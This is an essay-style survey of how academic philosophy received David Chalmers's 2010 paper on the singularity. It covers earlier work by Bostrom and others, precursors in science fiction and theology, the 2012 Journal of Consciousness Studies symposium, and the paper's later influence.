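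For everyone else, a superintelligence might use records such as brain scans, genes, videos, the person's writings and other people's memories to build something close to a functional isomorph. Chalmers asks whether a rebuilt Einstein would be Einstein. An optimist could say that Einstein had woken up, and a pessimist that this was only a copy of him. Two laboratories could each build an Einstein from the same records, which would raise the problem of BioDave and DigiDave again, except that neither candidate would have the original body.

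In his reply, Chalmers acknowledged that Einstein was a homage to Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain". He also apologised to Dennett for not citing "Where Am I?", a 1978 article that had influenced his discussion of uploading.

It isn't clear why a superintelligence would want to rebuild any particular one of the billions of people who have lived. Chalmers considers leaving money in a bank to pay for it, but doubts that the financial system will still matter after an intelligence explosion. He plans instead to write about artificial intelligence and uploading, hoping that some future being will reconstruct him to show him where he went wrong.

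## Was this academic philosophy's first serious engagement?

Chalmers was far from the first person to write about superintelligence and uploading, and he acknowledges in a footnote to the 2010 paper that others had discussed its main themes many times. In his 2012 reply, he describes the modest aim of putting the discussion on a "somewhat clearer and more rigorous analytic footing".

Others claimed more for Chalmers. Awret called him the first to provide "a detailed comprehensive philosophical analysis" of the singularity. Luke Muehlhauser called him the first to publish a major philosophy journal article on it. Neither statement implies that philosophers as a profession first took the idea seriously because of this paper.

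Each claim needs different evidence. Awret's claim is false if someone had already written an equally broad and careful analysis. Muehlhauser's is false if even one earlier article had appeared in a good enough journal. The claim about the profession depends on what other philosophers did before and after 2010.

### Earlier academic work

Chalmers thought that academic philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers should have found the singularity very interesting but hadn't. He suggested its speculative flavour had put them off. Although Good was an eminent academic, his 1965 article went largely unappreciated at the time.

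Three of the four exceptions Chalmers named weren't philosophers. Moravec was a roboticist. Hanson, an economist, had published his article in an engineering magazine. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had written a sceptical essay in 2005, in which he doubted that hardware trends are a good guide and that human-level AI should be expected within decades. He had also organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, a decade before Chalmers's paper.

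The fourth was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the strongest rival for priority. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated the brain's computing power, then asked when hardware would match it and how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The paper covers much of the same ground as Chalmers's first two premises. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he wrote that a superintelligence could improve its own hardware and code, leading to more advanced superintelligence. He also warned that such a machine need not have humanlike motives, and gave the example of one that values only making paperclips and turns the Earth into factories for them.

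Philosophers could easily have come across the 2003 paper. Susan Schneider reprinted it in the first edition of *Science Fiction and Philosophy* (2009), an anthology that added Chalmers's article in 2016. Bostrom also directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty and had organised several events on the subject.

Bostrom's early papers do not refute Awret. In them, Bostrom states the recursive step in a few sentences and doesn't consider whether a gain in intelligence carries over in full to the next design, the question Chalmers's third premise depends on. He also doesn't discuss whether an upload would be conscious or would be the same person. But the papers do show that at least one philosopher had been working seriously on superintelligence for twelve years.

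Philosophers had also begun to write about machine morality. Chalmers cites a 2004 paper by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders on when an artificial agent counts as a moral agent, and *Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, on how to build machines that make acceptable moral decisions. Neither work depends on machines designing better machines. Chalmers also cites Steve Omohundro, who wrote about self-improving systems and the goals they would tend to develop, but Omohundro is a computer scientist.

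On how to give an AI good values, Chalmers refers readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length web document from the Singularity Institute, which he says discusses most of the same issues in much more depth. His analysis covered a comprehensive range of topics, but by his own account, people outside universities had gone further on this one.

Philosophers had been arguing for decades about several of the topics that Chalmers brought together.

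| Part of Chalmers's paper | Academics who had already discussed it |
|---|---|
| Whether a machine could match human intelligence | Lucas, Dreyfus, Searle, Block, Penrose |
| Whether machines would then improve without human help | Good, Bostrom, Hanson |
| What values machines should have | Floridi and Sanders, Wallach and Allen, Omohundro, Bostrom |
| Whether a person could survive being copied or replaced | Parfit, Dennett |

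The second row, which includes the intelligence explosion, lists only one professional philosopher, Bostrom, the fewest of any row. If Chalmers's paper was the first serious engagement with any part of the argument, it was with the extension and amplification premises.

### Philosophers missing from the list

Chalmers could have added a few more philosophers to his exceptions. Steinhart's 32-page article on superhuman minds, *Supermachines and Superminds* (2003), appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a journal on philosophy and AI. He asked what kinds of mind could run on machines more powerful than a Turing machine, such as one that performs infinitely many steps in a finite time. The article is about what is logically possible. Steinhart wasn't predicting that anyone would build these machines, or that one generation of them would design the next. His article is closer to Bringsjord's ranking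 of machines than to Good's argument.

A better counterexample to Muehlhauser's claim is the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's 24-page paper *The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?*, published in 2008 in *Cosmos and History: The Journal of Natural and Social Philosophy*. Steinhart cites it in his commentary on Chalmers and connects it with Hegel's idea that the history of the world ends with Spirit fully knowing itself. Muehlhauser's claim can be true only if "major" excludes this journal.

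The answer then depends on whether the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* is a major philosophy journal. It publishes work by philosophers, neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists, and Awret describes its purpose as exploring controversies in science and the humanities. In a discussion under *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, one reader mentioned a ranking that put it above *Noûs* and *Ethics*, two of the most respected philosophy journals, and wondered whether the ranking was reliable. It is fairer to say that Chalmers was the first very well-known philosopher to publish a long article on the intelligence explosion in a widely read academic journal.

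The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar came to the subject independently at about the same time. His book *Humanity's End* (2010) criticises several advocates of radical enhancement, including Kurzweil. Agar argues that uploading is a bad bet even for someone who thinks it would probably work. He reasons that uploading kills the person if biological theorists are right, and that even if they are wrong, someone who refuses can still look forward to a good life because medicine will have improved enormously by then. Like the case for preferring gradual to instant uploading, his argument compares the options under each theory without deciding which theory is true. Agar's book doesn't meaningfully predate Chalmers's paper, but it makes it hard to credit Chalmers alone with bringing philosophers to the subject.

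### Older versions in science fiction and theology

Two of the commentators looked for much older versions of the idea. One was the writer Damien Broderick, who had already written a non-fiction book about the singularity, *The Spike* (1997), titled after his own name for it. His *Terrible Angels* (2012) opens gloomily, with people of the twenty-first century as ghosts haunting "a futurist dream a century old", and then surveys a long series of stories about accelerating change.

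Broderick describes technological progress as a series of S-shaped curves. Each technology improves quickly and then flattens out, but a new one replaces it and improves faster. On this view, progress can continue even though every method reaches a limit. Chalmers gave McDermott much the same answer, that more intelligent systems would keep inventing new methods. Both have the same gap, because they assume that there will always be a next method and that it will surpass the last.

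Broderick also recounts that the writer G. Harry Stine published an article in 1961 called *Science Fiction Is Too Conservative*, and another in 1985 to say that it still was. By 1996 many of Stine's predictions had turned out to be wildly optimistic. When Broderick asked Stine for his current view, he replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

Chalmers found these connections fascinating but pointed out that very few of the stories concern an intelligence explosion, and most are just about beings more intelligent than people. The closest is John Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), in which humans under attack from aliens design systems that design ever smarter systems, until one of them has the resources to win the war. Chalmers found less of this mechanism than he expected even in Vernor Vinge's fiction. Campbell's story appeared 33 years before Good's article, so the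 idea probably appeared first in science fiction. The argument for it did not, since a story can have each machine build a better one without explaining why it could.

In *The Singularity: Beyond Philosophy of Mind* (2012), Eric Steinhart traces the belief that intelligence shapes the universe back to the Greek philosophers Anaxagoras and Heraclitus, and finds a long tradition of thought in which intelligence keeps rising. Around 1900, the historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration, with reasoning that Steinhart considers strikingly similar to Kurzweil's. The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin was a leading figure in this tradition after the Second World War. In 1986, Frank Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow suggested that intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out.

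Most of these writers thought that something pushes the whole universe towards greater intelligence. Good and Chalmers did not need this assumption, because in their argument each machine uses an ability it has. Rejecting the idea of cosmic progress is therefore no reason to reject Chalmers's premises.

Steinhart's most original suggestion applies Good's recursion to God. He starts from an old objection to the argument that the universe must have a designer, namely that the designer would need a designer too:

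1. Suppose that each god was itself designed by an earlier god.
2. Each earlier god is either more divine than the next, equally divine, or less divine.
3. Steinhart thinks that the first two options have obvious fatal flaws.
4. So each earlier god is less divine, and the series begins with a least god.
5. Read forwards, the series consists of gods who each design a better one, just as each machine does in an intelligence explosion.

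Steinhart says there is no greatest god in this series, just as there is no biggest number. But an endless series of improvements can level off. If the gods' degrees of perfection were ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, each would surpass the one before, but none would reach 1. The problem of shrinking gains therefore arises for gods as well as machines, and Steinhart doesn't address it.

Steinhart uses the series to defend the idea of a singularity against failed predictions. If a singularity never happens here, our universe may be too primitive, and a later and better universe will have one. This makes the prediction almost impossible to refute, but it leaves open what most people want to know, which is whether an intelligence explosion will happen on Earth. Steinhart accepts this. Although Chalmers called the subject a matter of life or death, Steinhart writes that whether our universe has a singularity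 isn't very interesting from the point of view of metaphysics and the philosophy of religion.

Steinhart took the recursion in his series of gods from Good and his successors, so the series isn't evidence of an older theological version of the argument. His comparison between uploading and resurrection points to a more likely antecedent. The philosopher John Hick argued in *Death and Eternal Life* (1976) that God could raise the dead by creating exact replicas of them. Steinhart lists several Christian writers, the earliest from 1978, who explained resurrection through something much like uploading. These writers discussed whether a person could survive as a reconstruction before Chalmers asked whether a rebuilt Einstein would be Einstein.

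### Who answered Chalmers

The 2012 symposium is the best evidence of whether academic philosophy engaged. Chalmers counts 28 commentators, who wrote 26 articles. Nine of the commentators were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers. The other eleven were an economist, a physicist, a neuroscientist, a psychologist, a psychiatrist, a mathematician, a cyberneticist, a cultural theorist, two writers and a researcher at the Singularity Institute.

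Chalmers calls Arkady Plotnitsky a cultural theorist, but Awret also describes him as a philosopher, which would bring the number of philosophers to ten. On either count, philosophers were about a third of the contributors. Awret and Chalmers had planned a mixed group from the start.

Chalmers sorted the articles by their attitude to a singularity. Four held that one is likely, about eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical, and seven rejected it wholeheartedly. These add up to 25 because he didn't place Richard Brown's article on simulated worlds and zombies. Sorting the articles by their authors' fields gives a clearer picture.

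| Authors | Thought it likely | Sympathetic | Mildly sceptical | Wholly sceptical | Not placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers (8 articles) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AI researchers (8 articles) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Others (10 articles) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

(The first row includes Bostrom's article with Carl Shulman, who was the researcher from the Singularity Institute.)

Bostrom, the exception Chalmers had named, was the only philosopher among the contributors with a record of work on the intelligence explosion. None of the philosophers said that an explosion was likely, but Bringsjord was the only wholehearted sceptic among them. One shouldn't read too much into the percentages, because Awret invited many of the contributors and the rest chose to submit, and people who thought the subject ridiculous had little reason to write about it.

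Chalmers says that about twelve of the 26 articles focus on whether there will be a singularity or human-level AI. Only three of these have a philosopher as an author: Bringsjord's, Prinz's, and the one by Shulman and Bostrom. Of the other five articles by philosophers, two are about consciousness, two are about personal identity, and one, Steinhart's, is about theology and metaphysics.

Barry Dainton's article is the longest in the first issue, at 44 pages, compared with 24 for Hutter's and seven for Hanson's, according to the publisher, Imprint Academic. According to Awret, Dainton spends much of it on whether we are already uploads living in a virtual world, and concludes that the chance may be a good deal higher than it seems. He also distinguishes this worry from Descartes's doubt about whether anything outside the mind exists. The article is serious philosophy, but its argument is largely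 independent of whether machines will ever design better machines.

Three of the seven wholehearted sceptics addressed Chalmers's arguments in detail, and none of the 28 commentators made the proportionality thesis their main subject. So the philosophers who replied mostly discussed questions already familiar to their profession and said little about the new question the thesis raised.

Dennett, the best-known philosopher in the symposium, was openly dismissive. In a line quoted by readers discussing the journal issue online, he called thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime". He thought it distracted people from a much more serious threat, their growing enslavement to the internet. Chalmers answered this objection the same way he answered McDermott's worry about the environment.

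Early announcements named Ned Block, Paul Churchland and the science fiction writer Robert Sawyer among those who had agreed to contribute, and another list added Hubert Dreyfus. None of them is among the 28 contributors, and Awret's introduction doesn't mention them. People often drop out of special issues for ordinary reasons such as lack of time, so their absence isn't evidence of what they thought. Still, readers missed a direct exchange on premise 1, since Block and Dreyfus had each published a classic objection to machine intelligence and Chalmers had replied to both in the target article.

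The symposium also did less for the subject's reputation than its supporters hoped. Some expected it to let younger academics publish on AI without embarrassment. But when the first issue appeared, readers discussing it under *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* were dismayed by Tipler's article. One asked whether the Singularity Institute should want to be associated with such thinking. Another noted that special issues often get lighter peer review than ordinary submissions, though he didn't know whether this one had. An invitation to a debate is weaker evidence of a profession's respect than an article that editors accept on its own merits.

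### A hostile reception in New York

Chalmers had already met resistance from Massimo Pigliucci, who heard him speak at the City University of New York in November 2009 and wrote about the talk the next day on his blog, Rationally Speaking. Pigliucci thought that Chalmers had read too much science fiction and that talks like this one give philosophy "a bad name".

Besides his complaints about definitions and defeaters, Pigliucci objected that Chalmers had extrapolated from the growth of computing power, which is a bad way to predict anything unless one understands the causes behind the trend. He also accused Chalmers of shifting the burden of proof by stating each premise and leaving others to show that it was false.

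Neither objection works against the published paper, in which Chalmers says that hardware extrapolation is not a good guide and gives a separate argument for each premise. It is hard to know how much the talk differed from the paper. Pigliucci reported that Chalmers denied using the word "extrapolation", while several colleagues remembered hearing it. A reader of the blog, who linked to a video of the talk, replied that Chalmers did define AI, AI+ and AI++.

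Pigliucci's post was a blogger's quick reaction and included jokes about Chalmers's haircut, but he later joined the discussion in print. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophical work, lists his chapter *Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Counter-Analysis* (2014), which appeared in the same collection as Chalmers's chapter on uploading. Five years after comparing the talk unfavourably with *Battlestar Galactica*, Pigliucci had written a scholarly reply to part of it. This is some evidence that Chalmers had succeeded in getting philosophers to engage, but once again they engaged with uploading.

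### What later writers used

Citation counts can't settle how much the paper influenced philosophers, but they suggest that many of its readers came from outside philosophy. A research portal at the Australian National University lists 427 citations, while PhilArchive, which concentrates on philosophy, lists 70. The two databases cover different publications and the counts may date from different times, so the difference between them isn't a reliable count of citations from outside philosophy.

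PhilArchive displays four of the 70 works that cite Chalmers's paper. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), in *Ethics*, is about whether to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous good to a modest good that is certain. Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares AI systems with organisations. In 2024, Brett Karlan and Colin Allen wrote about wisdom in learning machines. Only the fourth, Thorstad's article, is mainly about the intelligence explosion. The sample is small, but it fits the general pattern of philosophers citing the paper as a standard reference on superintelligence while writing about something else.

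The part on uploading had a clearer effect. *papers on AI and computation* describes it as more or less the first time Chalmers had written about personal identity. Wiley and Koene, and later Weber, argued over whether gradual uploading is safer than copying, the comparison at the centre of Chalmers's discussion. The 2020 PhilPapers survey also asked about uploading, but Chalmers runs that survey with the philosopher David Bourget, so the question doesn't show that other philosophers had taken up the subject independently.

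Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did far more than Chalmers's paper to make the intelligence explosion a respectable subject, and Bostrom mostly used his own terms. He avoided "singularity" because it had too many senses and utopian associations. He didn't adopt Chalmers's labels AI+ and AI++, which have hardly caught on anywhere, and he described the growth of intelligence with his own formula instead of a proportionality thesis.

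The symposium did influence Bostrom's book. He names Chalmers and Moravec as having used evolution to argue that human-level AI is feasible, then condenses the reply that he and Shulman had written for the journal, including their estimate of the computing power needed to repeat evolution and their discussion of selection effects. Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role, but it is the part of his paper that Bostrom discusses most directly.

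Other academics were already working on the subject when the symposium appeared. In 2012 Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume in which commentators reply to many of the chapters. It includes an overview by Steinhart, the philosopher James Moor and two others, as well as Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter on the intelligence explosion, with a reply by Hanson. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport and the philosopher Aaron Sloman also wrote replies. Steinhart, Hanson, Schmidhuber and Bringsjord contributed to both projects, so the two drew on much the same small group of people.

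Philosophers took longer to test Chalmers's formulation of the explosion itself. The first article-length attack on the proportionality thesis in a mainstream philosophy journal seems to have been Thorstad's, in *Philosophical Studies*, about fifteen years later. Thorstad treats Chalmers and Bostrom as the two main defenders of the singularity hypothesis and answers them separately because their arguments for growth differ.

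Economists who study AI research have gone back to Good rather than to either of them. Cunningham and colleagues dispute his claim directly, and their condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not use AI+ or a proof by induction.
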